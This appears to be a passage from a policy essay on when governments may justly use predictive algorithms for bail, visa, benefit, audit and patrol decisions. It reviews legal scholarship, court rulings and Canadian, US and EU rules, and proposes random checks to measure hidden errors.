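In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq asks whether people should have a right to have a human decide their case. EU data-protection law gives a limited right of this kind. Huq finds no good general argument for such a right and tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

Huq limits the argument to decisions that suit machine learning, which are those that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past records for. This excludes most trials, which depend on disputed events and moral judgments, but includes welfare claims and the predictions that judges make at bail and sentencing. For these decisions, Huq argues, models often make fewer mistakes than people do.

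Accurate tools still make errors. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing help because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq holds that a wrong result doesn't by itself prove a legal or moral wrong, which depends on whether the system that produced the result was sound. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that a few of the people they convict will be innocent.

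Huq doubts that letting everyone like Taylor appeal to a human official would reduce mistakes overall. People who deserved their refusal will appeal too, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Two hundred appeal, including 40 of the wrongly refused, and the official judges 70 per cent of appeals correctly. The official reverses 28 wrong refusals but wrongly approves 48 other people, so the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 120.

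Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on how bad each mistake is. Huq rightly says that wrong approvals have victims, since the money could have gone to somebody in need. But anyone who thinks that wrongly refusing housing is twice as bad as wrongly granting it should keep the appeal in this example. Taylor's problem was also unusually easy to fix, because the mistake was in a record that anybody could check, and correcting a record is much simpler than second-guessing a forecast.

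Huq then disputes the claim that the state must give reasons, since governments often act without them. Legislatures pass statutes without explaining them, and the Supreme Court turns away most appeals without saying why. Those examples are very different from locking somebody up, and Huq accepts that some coercive acts need better grounds than a hunch. But on this view a model's predictions do have grounds, because people chose the outcome, the training data and the features for a purpose. Since they made those choices before any particular person's case arose, the choices work like a general rule and guard against personal whim.

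So a person can demand a good model and go to court if the model is bad. Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean more than the statistical property in the table. The tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. Huq leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, reaches a similar position from the rules that already bind US agencies, which have never required exhaustive reasons. Coglianese argues that an agency could satisfy them by describing the type of algorithm and its objective, and showing that it meets the objective at least as well as the current process. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Courts also tend to defer to agencies on technical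 matters. In a 1983 nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court told judges to be "most deferential" to predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but it didn't end deference on technical findings.

The thermometer is a good comparison for only some models. Anybody can test a thermometer in melting ice, because the correct reading is known to be zero degrees Celsius. Coglianese suggests testing a model on randomly selected cases that officials also decide in the usual way, perhaps with a panel of experts to examine the disagreements. This test measures how often the model agrees with officials. For disability claims, where a competent examiner's judgment is about the best standard available, agreement is close to accuracy. But a bail model could agree with judges in every case and so repeat all their mistaken detentions.

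Coglianese also concedes that hearings and reasons, besides improving accuracy, give people a chance to speak to somebody who listens. Coglianese would meet that need with a "right to human empathy", or contact with an official who offers help and attention, while the model still makes the decision. Such contact may comfort a person who has lost a benefit, but it gives them nothing to use in an appeal.

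### What a test record leaves out

Berman imagines a judge who decides that Capricorns aged 18 to 25 with no stable family relationships are more likely to jump bail. The defence would object, and everyone would agree that the star sign was irrelevant. A model might give weight to star signs without anybody knowing, so the defendant's lawyer could dispute its conclusion but not the premise behind it.

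Testing is a partial safeguard against irrelevant factors. If star signs predict nothing, a model that relies heavily on them will do badly on new cases, and validation will expose it, but a model that relies on them slightly can pass. Suppose the star sign pushes 50 borderline defendants out of 10,000 over the threshold for jail. Overall accuracy can change by at most half a percentage point, which a validation study could easily miss, even though the star sign determined the result for those 50 people. An auditor with access to the model could find them by changing the birth dates and running the files again, but defendants don't have that access.

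The harder case is a fact that looks irrelevant but does predict. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, supposes that a model links accidents among long-haul truck drivers to their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. An agency could write those facts into its licensing rules. Bell expects courts would strike down such a rule as arbitrary unless the agency could show why these traits make someone a dangerous driver. Bell argues that people should gain or lose a licence through their conduct, and that a driver who raises a credit score to keep one is no safer on the road. Bell notes that Coglianese has taken a more optimistic view of such rules.

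If the agency kept the rule inside a model, it would be applying criteria it had never announced. Bell compares this with *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB* (1998). A company had refused to bargain with a union, citing a "reasonable doubt" that most of its workers still supported it. The National Labor Relations Board had announced that standard, but in practice it required employers to prove that the union had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another, even if it applies the second consistently. Bell thinks an agency that uses such a model does the same thing, and that testing the model's accuracy would not cure the fault, because the Board's error was not about accuracy.

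The comparison fits some predictions better than others. If a statute asks how likely a defendant is to miss court, a model that estimates that probability is applying the announced standard, though by an unfamiliar method. Bell accepts that models excel at such questions. The objection is much stronger when the model predicts something other than what the law asks about, for example when the legal standard is danger and the model predicts arrests.

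The case against relying on tested accuracy is also strong when the legal question is about the past. Bell and Huq both discuss a computer whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. That figure is a sensible basis for predicting its colour tomorrow. A witness is better evidence of its colour last night, because the witness would have reported a different colour if the screen had been red, while the figure would have stayed the same. For the same reason, a score can't establish that a particular claimant lied last year, even if nine-tenths of claimants with that score did.

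### Where nobody can measure the accuracy

The question of whether test results can replace reasons arises only where an agency has test results. In the invented county, judges released 50 of the 250 defendants with a score of 60 per cent, and 30 of those 50 missed court. Nobody knows what the 200 people in jail would have done. If all of them would have come to court, 12 per cent of the whole group would have missed it. If none would have come, the figure is 92 per cent. The county can truthfully say that its score is calibrated among released defendants, but that claim is based on every defendant in the lowest group and only a fifth of those in the highest. The county has the least evidence about the people it most wants to detain, and it would have none if judges jailed the whole group.

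Huq and Coglianese set conditions that should exclude such uses. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable where the state lacks the data to measure what it wants to predict, and mentions critics who make that complaint about tools for predicting violence. Coglianese makes validation part of the agency's justification. Yet Huq lists bail among the decisions that suit machines. Some of the evidence that people make predictions worse comes from probation officers who adjusted risk scores for offenders living in the community. Researchers could see whether those offenders reoffended, and so whether the officer or the score had been right, but nobody can check this for a defendant in jail.

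Randomised trials and comparisons between strict and lenient judges can show that one way of deciding makes fewer mistakes than another, which is a good reason to choose the better method. But a detained person or refused visa applicant still can't learn from these comparisons how often the chosen method is wrong, and that information was supposed to make up for the missing explanation.

The defence works well for searches of suitcases and cars, where officers learn at once whether the prediction was right. It also works for choosing which tax returns or benefit claims to examine, but the agency should not impose a penalty on the basis of an accurate flag alone. If it can check a flag at all, it can usually do so before it takes any money. An official who opens the file and finds undeclared income has a reason to give the claimant. Home searches are different because the search itself does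 the harm, so US law requires grounds beforehand.

### Human judges and officers are opaque too

Defenders of prediction reply that human decisions are no less opaque. A judge who calls a defendant evasive may be reacting to an accent, perhaps without knowing it. Berman concedes that police officers sometimes invent reasons for a stop, and that American courts will uphold the stop if a valid reason existed, whatever the officer's real motive.

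The reply shows that opacity alone can't disqualify a model, because the same rule would disqualify most judges. It also shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a decision is correct. Anyone who objects to a score therefore has to compare it with the judgment of the official who would otherwise decide.

The weakness of human judgment doesn't show that stated reasons are worthless. A judge who says "you missed two hearings in March" makes a claim the defence can disprove with hospital records, even if the judge had other motives. Courts can also throw out a jury's verdict when a juror has openly relied on racial stereotypes. These checks catch only some bad decisions, but a score given without reasons allows neither. We also can't learn how accurate a model is from human errors. If a county doesn't know how often its judges jail harmless people, adding an untested score gives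 it a second unknown error rate.

### Models that people can read

One proposed solution is to use only models simple enough to read, such as a published points system. This would answer several of the objections. A star sign would be easy to spot in a list of nine factors, lawyers could correct wrong entries, and the agency would have announced the standard it applies, as *Allentown Mack* requires.

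A readable model also helps the official who uses it. Bell points out that people can't sensibly adjust a score unless they know how much weight it already gives each fact. A judge who sees a high score and two missed hearings may treat the hearings as an extra reason for detention, even though they already raised the score. With the Public Safety Assessment, the judge can look up the points and avoid counting the hearings twice.

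The usual objection to simple models, which Berman shares, is that they predict less accurately. The loss of accuracy may be small in criminal justice, where even complicated tools predict only moderately well. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses far more information. That result may not carry over to border screening, where the records are larger and more varied.

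Readable models leave other things hidden. The published points don't show why young defendants miss court more often, or whether the designers chose the right outcome to predict. They can't include a fact that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's new job. Bell's rule for truck drivers would be perfectly readable, which would let a court see that it was unfair. Readable models are no better than opaque ones at exposing mistaken detentions.

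### A human who makes the final decision

Governments have relied much more on another remedy, in which a model advises and a person decides. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that take this approach. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress officials' discretion to disagree with the model, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement, though none of them defines the word.

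Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require. In experiments, people often reject an algorithm's good advice and follow its bad advice because they are poor at telling the two apart. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Training reduces this deference but does not remove it. Scores can also change officials' priorities. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score.

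The studies that Green reviews found that explanations didn't make people better at using predictions, though many of the policies assume that they do. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong predictions more, and in one experiment this happened even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the model worked. Letting people see inside a model could also make them worse at noticing its mistakes, perhaps because they had more to take in. The benefits of readable models may therefore depend on a lawyer or auditor with time to study them rather than on a busy official.

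Judges in American courts often ignore the score. In several places they detained many defendants whom a tool had recommended for release, and they treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts both patterns as harmful. The racial gap is troubling however accurate the score is. The extra detentions are harder to judge, because calling them mistakes assumes that the tool was right about how those defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe.

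Huq draws on similar evidence from sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, a sort of points system, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. More discretion did not bring the careful attention to individuals that its supporters hoped for, though a difference between two judges doesn't show which sentence was right.

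Some evidence favours human oversight. Green cites an evaluation of the child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. In the Dane County trial, too, the judge made fewer mistakes than the bail score alone would have.

A broader 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone helps to reconcile these results. It combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of these experiments involved officials deciding real cases, but the pattern suggests that an agency can't know whether a human check is a safeguard until it has measured the official and the model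 separately.

Officials deciding on detention or entry can discover their mistakes only when they overrule a flag and release or admit somebody. They will therefore learn from experience that overruling is risky, whether or not the flags are accurate.

Green sees some promising designs. In experiments, people used predictions better when they had to make a preliminary decision first. Agencies could also require written reasons for departing from a score. But Green warns that a human who decides in name only can shield the people who chose the system from blame. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, both Detroit's police chief and the technology companies blamed the officers who had used the facial recognition match.

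### What courts have accepted

The leading American judgment, *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), relies on the human decision-maker. In it, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS at sentencing by seven votes to none. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the tool's developer had said that he did not design it for sentencing.

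Under the judgment, a judge may not use the score to make a sentence longer or shorter, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge may use it to inform choices such as the terms of probation. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel, each score must come with warnings that the method is secret, that studies have questioned whether it rates too many black offenders as high risk, and that it has not been validated in Wisconsin.

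That last warning means the court did not accept tested accuracy in place of reasons. It had neither a full explanation of the score nor a test on the state's own population, and it relied on the judge's discretion to make up for the lack of both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and it can't do that if it may only support decisions the judge would have reached anyway.

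Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted sentencing judges who consider such a tool to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That would give an appeal court reasoning to review. This safeguard would still depend on judges knowing how much the score had influenced them, and Green's evidence suggests that they often don't.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken explanation more seriously. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's commentary on the judgment, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand the automated decision and challenge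 it, according to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used and how. It doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula wouldn't count as an explanation. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Evidence that the scores are accurate on average would not satisfy the duty to explain.

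The ruling interprets the EU's general data-protection law, which covers public bodies as well as companies but excludes criminal investigations. A separate directive restricts automated decisions by police and prosecutors. The right also applies only to automated decisions, but having an officer sign each refusal may not be enough for an agency to avoid it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a government office that relies on a score in this way.

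Such an explanation would help a refused visitor. If she learned that two more years in her job would have changed the result, she could correct the dates in her file or apply again later. But neither she nor the office could prove whether she would have gone home on time.

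## Rules for deciding where predictions may be used

A visa office can explain every refusal and still never learn which refusals were mistakes. Officials have to decide whether they can accept that before they choose a predictive tool. Scholars have published several tests to help them, which differ mainly in what a tool must outperform and who must prove that it does.

### What the published tests ask

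Coglianese, writing for US federal agencies, starts with three conditions that a task must roughly meet before machine learning is worth considering. The agency needs a goal precise enough to state mathematically, many records of similar past cases, and records that resemble the cases where it will use the tool.

Setting a precise goal is harder than it sounds. US regulators used to judge packaging for medicines and household chemicals by whether children could open it. Many adults also struggled to open it, so they left the containers open, and the regulators had to redefine the goal. A bail tool designed only to reduce missed hearings has a similarly incomplete goal, because it ignores the people whom a court jails needlessly. Coglianese contrasts the records available for diagnosing black lung disease in miners, where X-rays are plentiful and alike, with those for asylum claims, which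 depend on circumstances that seldom repeat.

A tool that meets these conditions must then improve on the present process. Coglianese suggests comparing the two on accuracy, speed, cost, consistency and effects on the public, with a rough score for each factor instead of a single total in dollars. The tool doesn't have to do better on every factor. Officials should also consider the risk of lawsuits and public anger, which rises with the stakes and with how much the tool determines the result. Coglianese doesn't think high stakes rule out using a tool, since they make any gain in accuracy more valuable.

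This comparison suits inspections, where an inspector finds out what is there. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite an estimate that machine learning could help regulators identify up to 600 per cent more violators of water pollution rules. They also cite the New York bail simulation, which is more doubtful evidence for automation. Read strictly, the condition that past records must resemble future cases would exclude most bail tools, because their records cover only released defendants. Coglianese illustrates the condition with economic forecasts in a pandemic and does not apply it to outcomes that the decision itself prevents.

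Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, start from the opposite presumption. They use "predictive optimization" to mean machine learning that predicts a future outcome for an individual and so helps decide what happens to that person. They list seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as arrests differ from crimes.
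- The tool learns from a different population from the one it is used on.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately.
- When groups have different base rates, a calibrated tool can't give them equal false-positive rates.
- Proper appeals use up the savings that justified the tool.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores.

The researchers reviewed 387 articles and reports, found 47 candidate systems and chose eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and tools for child protection, hiring and credit. They report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. They infer that new systems will probably have the same flaws, so developers should have to answer 27 questions to justify a system before anyone uses it.

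Their evidence is uneven. Many of the 56 judgments rest on similar systems or on the researchers' own reasoning, partly because developers publish so little. The eight systems were also chosen for their importance, so they are weak evidence about lower-stakes uses. Some of the faults are concrete, though. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the score, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. A county can check for this difference before adopting the tool.

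In the version published in 2024, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. A tool can fall short of those promises and still make fewer mistakes than a judge. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, so they, like Coglianese, have to compare it with the status quo. They start from a presumption against the tool, however, and would keep it out if nobody can show whether it or the official makes fewer mistakes. Coglianese's framework has no such presumption, but it seems to lead to the same answer, since an agency that can't measure an improvement hasn't shown one.

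Wang and colleagues' definition also leaves out several decisions that matter here. It excludes software that forecasts crime by area, because that software makes no prediction about individuals, and flags on suitcases, because they concern what is in the suitcase now rather than a future event. Wang and colleagues say they don't mean to approve everything outside the definition.

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that an agency adopting a tool get the missing comparison by keeping a random share of cases for staff to decide in the old way. The Social Security Administration could, for example, switch off its error-checking software for a random sample of disability cases. Random choice matters because offices that volunteer for a change may differ from those that refuse. When the agency allowed offices to choose whether to group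 similar claims, those that volunteered had fewer errors and shorter processing times than those that refused, but they may also have had keener managers. Continued comparison would also show when a model has gone out of date, give the agency a standard to hold a contractor to, and keep enough staff in practice to do the work unaided.

Engstrom and Ho acknowledge problems with the practice. Staff who have worked with the software may look only for the errors it flags, and staff who fear for their jobs may try unusually hard on the comparison cases. People in the comparison group also miss any benefit of the software. Engstrom and Ho expect few agencies to volunteer, since an agency gains more from announcing successes than from finding faults. They suggest that Congress, the president or the courts could require the practice.

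The Dane County trial already provided such a benchmark for bail, though it measured only the change in mistaken detentions, not their total number.

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, go further, arguing that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates the US Constitution. They reason that courts applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* have to weigh the risk of error, so agencies have to measure it. They write about benefits, where human decisions are often faulty. In 2023, agencies made nearly half of their refusals of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice. The argument is a good answer to agencies that benefit from not knowing their error rates, but *Kashem v. Barr*, the No-Fly case, suggests that judges may not accept it in security cases.

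### What official rules require in December 2026

A binding rule has to specify which systems it applies to. Engstrom notes that a definition limited to sophisticated machine learning misses cruder tools that governments have used for decades, while a broad one covers almost everything a modern government does. The narrow definition would exclude Robodebt, which involved no machine learning.

Canada defines automated decision-making broadly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in a decision about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says this includes fraud scores, triage by machine-defined criteria and decisions about who may enter Canada, even when an officer makes the final decision. Software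 that only does arithmetic or applies a clear legal criterion is exempt. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not have been exempt, because officials used it instead of the fortnightly assessment the law required.

A Canadian department must publish an impact assessment before using a system. The assessment uses the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place the system on one of four levels, which reflect how serious, lasting and reversible its effects are.

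| Level | Typical effects | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software alone | No special approval |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | Software alone | No special approval |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

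The higher levels also require stricter outside review and individual explanations for people who are refused. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments of 24 June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring, transparency and the accountability of senior officials.

No other official rule gives lasting harm as much weight as the directive does, but its grading doesn't consider whether a decision's mistakes will stay hidden. Departments must monitor outcomes, but a visa office will see outcomes only for the visitors it admitted. At the top two levels, the main safeguard is that a person makes the decision, which helps only if that person can tell when the software is wrong. The directive also doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems or the courts.

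US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memo. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact unless they explain in writing why a particular system doesn't qualify. These uses include forecasting crime, scoring individuals for law enforcement, assessing foreigners' risk in immigration or detention cases, and deciding benefit claims.

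An agency with a high-impact system must test it under realistic conditions, write an impact assessment, keep monitoring it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people seek human review. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and after that date they must stop using any system that doesn't, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver because a requirement would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work.

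The memo still covers a system when a human signs the decision, but it may not cover one whose output isn't the "principal basis" for that decision. An agency can describe a flag as one factor among many, and an outsider would struggle to prove that an officer who spent two minutes on the file relied mainly on the flag. The memo does not apply to national security systems or to state courts, which use most bail scores. A later administration can also withdraw it without asking Congress.

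The EU regulates predictions by subject. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts about a crime. The ban covers predictions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to software that ranks neighbourhoods by crime risk.

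The Act classes many other uses as high-risk. In migration, these include assessing the risk a traveller poses and helping to examine visa and asylum applications. Others include giving police scores for how likely people are to reoffend, helping judges apply the law to facts, and deciding on public benefits. Software that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings does not count as a law-enforcement system. Developers must document the accuracy of high-risk systems and design them so that people can oversee them. People affected by a decision can generally ask for an explanation of the system's role.

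Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the package's final approval. The duties for the uses listed here now start on 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until 2030 to comply for systems they already have in service.

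Of the three sets of rules, the EU's comes closest to addressing hidden errors. Developers of high-risk systems must use sufficiently representative data and identify gaps in it. A bail or visa model whose records contain no outcomes for the people refused has an obvious gap, but the Act leaves developers and regulators to decide how to fill it. An agency could comply with any of these rules and still not know how many people it had wrongly turned away. Two programme designs would help it find out.

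### Using a prediction only in a person's favour

Under one-way use, an agency acts on a prediction only to release, approve or speed up a case. The resulting mistakes are visible, as when software approves a visitor who then overstays. Only an official can refuse a case.

Canada's automated positive findings on visitor visas work like this, though an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible. In the US Social Security Administration's Quick Disability Determinations process, a model picks out disability claims that are very likely to succeed, and a team of staff decides those first. ICE's detention software worked the opposite way once it could no longer recommend release.

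Moving some claims to the front of the queue may make other claimants wait longer. In a hypothetical office, 1,000 claims are waiting and staff decide 50 a day, so the last claimant waits 20 days. The office uses a tool to choose 100 claims and moves them to the front. If these take as long as other claims, they take two days, and everybody they overtake waits longer. If they are clear enough to decide twice as fast, they take one day and the whole queue finishes in 19. Claimants near the back then wait up to a day less, while those near the front who weren't chosen wait up to a day longer. Engstrom and Ho warn that an agency that fast-tracks too many claims can lengthen the wait for the rest. They also ask whether people who apply on paper differ in age, race or region from those the process favours, and whether the agency could spend some of its savings on the paper applicants.

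Officers who know that software approves the easy cases can also become suspicious of any application that reaches them. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed's complaint about Canadian visa flags would then apply even if no file carried a flag. The department could reduce this suspicion by sending officers a random share of the applications the software would have approved, without marking them.

The same random sample would also reveal some hidden errors. Suppose software would approve 10,000 visitors. The department lets it approve 9,000 and sends the other 1,000, chosen at random, to officers as ordinary files. Of the 9,000, 90 overstay, or 1 per cent, so about 10 of the 1,000 would be expected to overstay if admitted. The officers refuse 50 of the 1,000. Even if they caught all the likely overstayers, about 40 of those refusals would have been mistakes. The department still can't identify the people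 wrongly refused, and the method gives no information about applicants whom the software would never approve. But the calculation takes little work and gives a rough estimate of a previously unknown error rate.

### Random exceptions

An agency can learn about the people it treats harshly by randomly choosing a few to treat leniently, and about the people it passes over by checking a few of them. The methods are similar, but their drawbacks are very different.

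Random checks are the easy case. The Regulatory Review's *Using Rigorous Policy Pilots to Improve Governance* (2019) notes that American governments have used randomization for about two centuries. The US tax authority has audited random samples of returns for decades to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. These audits fall mostly on honest people, who lose time and may pay an accountant, and anyone who learns of an audit may assume there was a reason for it. Abby Wood and Christian Grose, who discuss audits in the publication, therefore stress a transparent process. An agency can help by saying that it chose some targets by lottery.

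Randomness can also weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing. Engstrom and Ho mention another remedy, which is to add an arrest to the training data only if it was surprising given the model's forecast. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen streets would give a further check, particularly if analysts count only crimes that the public reports, not those that officers find on patrol.

Random release is much harder to justify. In the earlier bail example, 60 of the 200 jailed defendants would have missed court. If the court released 20 of them at random, it would expect six to miss court. If six did, the true share could plausibly be anything from about 12 to 54 per cent. With 200 random releases over several years and 60 missed hearings, the range would narrow to about 24 to 37 per cent. A small court might never make enough random releases to produce a useful estimate.

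Releasing some flagged people at random may be reasonable when the risk is a missed hearing, but the harm is much greater when the risk is violence. If 7.5 per cent of flagged people would commit a violent crime, as in the earlier example of a violence flag, releasing 200 of them at random would free about 185 harmless people and lead to about 15 violent crimes. Supporters can point out that the 185 would otherwise have been detained for months without anyone knowing they were harmless. But the victims would still be identifiable, and a public official would have signed each attacker's release order.

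The law also limits random release. A federal judge who finds by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would protect the public can't let a lottery overrule that finding, so random release is plausible only in borderline cases, where the judge would regard either decision as justified. Wang and colleagues favor partial lotteries for college places and research grants but doubt that they suit bail, where equal treatment matters more. The Dane County and Utah trials avoided most of these difficulties by randomizing whether the judge saw the score, while leaving the judge responsible for every release.

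Visas fall between audits and bail. A consulate could admit a random tenth of the applicants it would narrowly refuse for fear of an overstay, then count how many leave on time. Immigration law has used lotteries before, since the diversity visa that Congress created in 1990 allotted places at random among people who met basic requirements. A government would probably object that visitors have to earn admission and that it need not take risks to test its own officers. Declining to run the test is a political choice, and a government that makes it should stop claiming to know how accurate its refusals are.

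### Six questions, in order

An agency could apply these tests and designs in sequence, with each answer limiting what the later ones can justify. A good accuracy figure therefore can't justify using a prediction that nobody could check.

1. **What exactly does the tool predict, and when could somebody find out whether it was right?** If no event could settle it, or the law asks about something else, the agency should not use the prediction.
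2. **Will the agency's next step show that a flag was wrong?** If not, the agency should use the prediction only in a person's favour, or add random exceptions that are lawful and safe enough. If it can do neither, the prediction should not count against anybody.
3. **How much harm would a wrong flag do before anyone corrected it?** If the harm would last, officials should check the flag before they act. If the check itself is what does the harm, as with a home search, they need separate grounds.
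4. **Does the tool beat the present officials, and a simple published rule, on a random sample of local cases?** If the agency can't run the comparison, it should start with a small trial.
5. **Can the person learn of the decision, see what it relied on and have it changed in time?** Secrecy is easier to excuse for a bag search than for a refusal that the law says must have reasons.
6. **Who will publish the errors, and who can switch the tool off?** Publicising only the successes, as DHS does with its border model, isn't enough.

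Coglianese would probably put the comparison with present officials earlier, since a tool that does no better than they do isn't worth examining further. Wang and colleagues would first ask whether the agency needs a prediction at all. Helping defendants get to court may reduce missed hearings more than predicting who will miss them. That question is a fair addition, although a court that has sent every reminder it can will still have to make decisions about some defendants.

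### Six decisions

The table gives one set of answers. Visibility and harm, which also sort these decisions into a grid, do most of the work.

| Decision | Does a wrong flag show? | Harm before correction | Use that the questions allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol allocation | Partly, since patrols may deter the crime | Small per visit, larger if police keep returning | Choosing streets, with some patrols sent at random |
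| Bag search | At once | Minutes | Choosing bags, with some random searches |
| Tax audit | Usually, after any appeal | Months of worry and cost | Choosing returns, with some random audits |
| Benefit-fraud flag | Only if staff check the records | Brief if payments continue | Opening a check, never stopping money |
| Bail | No, if the judge detains | Lasting | Supporting release |
| Visa refusal | No | From a lost holiday to years apart | Approving or speeding up |

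Bag searches should be the least controversial use of predictions, as long as the flag concerns what is in the bag. An undated forecast that the passenger may attack somebody fails the first question. People may still object to a model that flags travellers of one nationality for searches far more often than others, however accurate it is. The random searches would at least show whether the extra searches reflect a difference in what officers find.

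Patrol allocation looks like an almost equally easy case, but residents of a heavily policed street may disagree, because repeated stops and minor arrests add up. No resident has an individual decision to appeal, so they have no good way to get errors corrected. An elected council could debate the forecasts and end their use, but only some people will accept that as a substitute.

The main disagreement about tax audits is over the goal. A model that maximises the share of audits that end in a correction will tend to select simple returns with obvious mistakes, many of them from people on low incomes. A model that maximises the money recovered will select complicated returns from the rich, and its audits will more often recover nothing after a long dispute. Both models could pass every test of accuracy. Choosing between them means deciding whom the state should audit, and a legislature or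 minister ought to make that decision openly.

The rule against stopping benefit payments on a flag alone means that some money is lost to fraud. Ho and colleagues cite an official estimate that fraud took about $100 billion of US unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or 11 per cent of the total. Governments seldom recover money that reaches organised gangs. Some officials would therefore allow a short suspension when there is specific evidence, such as 40 claims that share one bank account, with a human decision within days. That seems defensible because the evidence concerns the claim itself and the claimant can answer it, which is not possible with a score based on resemblance to past fraudsters.

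People disagree most about bail. Those who want the best available decision will let a score count for or against release if it reduces mistaken detentions in a local randomised trial, even though nobody knows how many there are in total. Others think the state owes each prisoner a case about that particular person, which fewer mistakes on average doesn't supply. The second view fits *Salerno* better, but where bail hearings last only seconds, refusing to use the score protects prisoners very little.

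Both views can accept using a tested score to recommend release, because the county can see when a released person misses court and adjust. The county would have to check whether judges start treating the lack of a recommendation as a reason for jail, by comparing their decisions about similar defendants before and after it introduces the score.

People disagree about how much a government owes to foreigners who apply for visas from abroad. Someone who thinks it owes them only a lawful decision may accept an opaque overstay score as a tie-breaker for tourists, since a refused tourist loses a holiday and can apply again. The same person might reject its use against a citizen's spouse. Predictions of terrorism are different because attacks are too rare, and their timing too uncertain, to test any model. To judge that risk, an officer needs specific intelligence about the applicant, and a rule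 allowing one-way use of predictions wouldn't stop the officer from acting on that intelligence.
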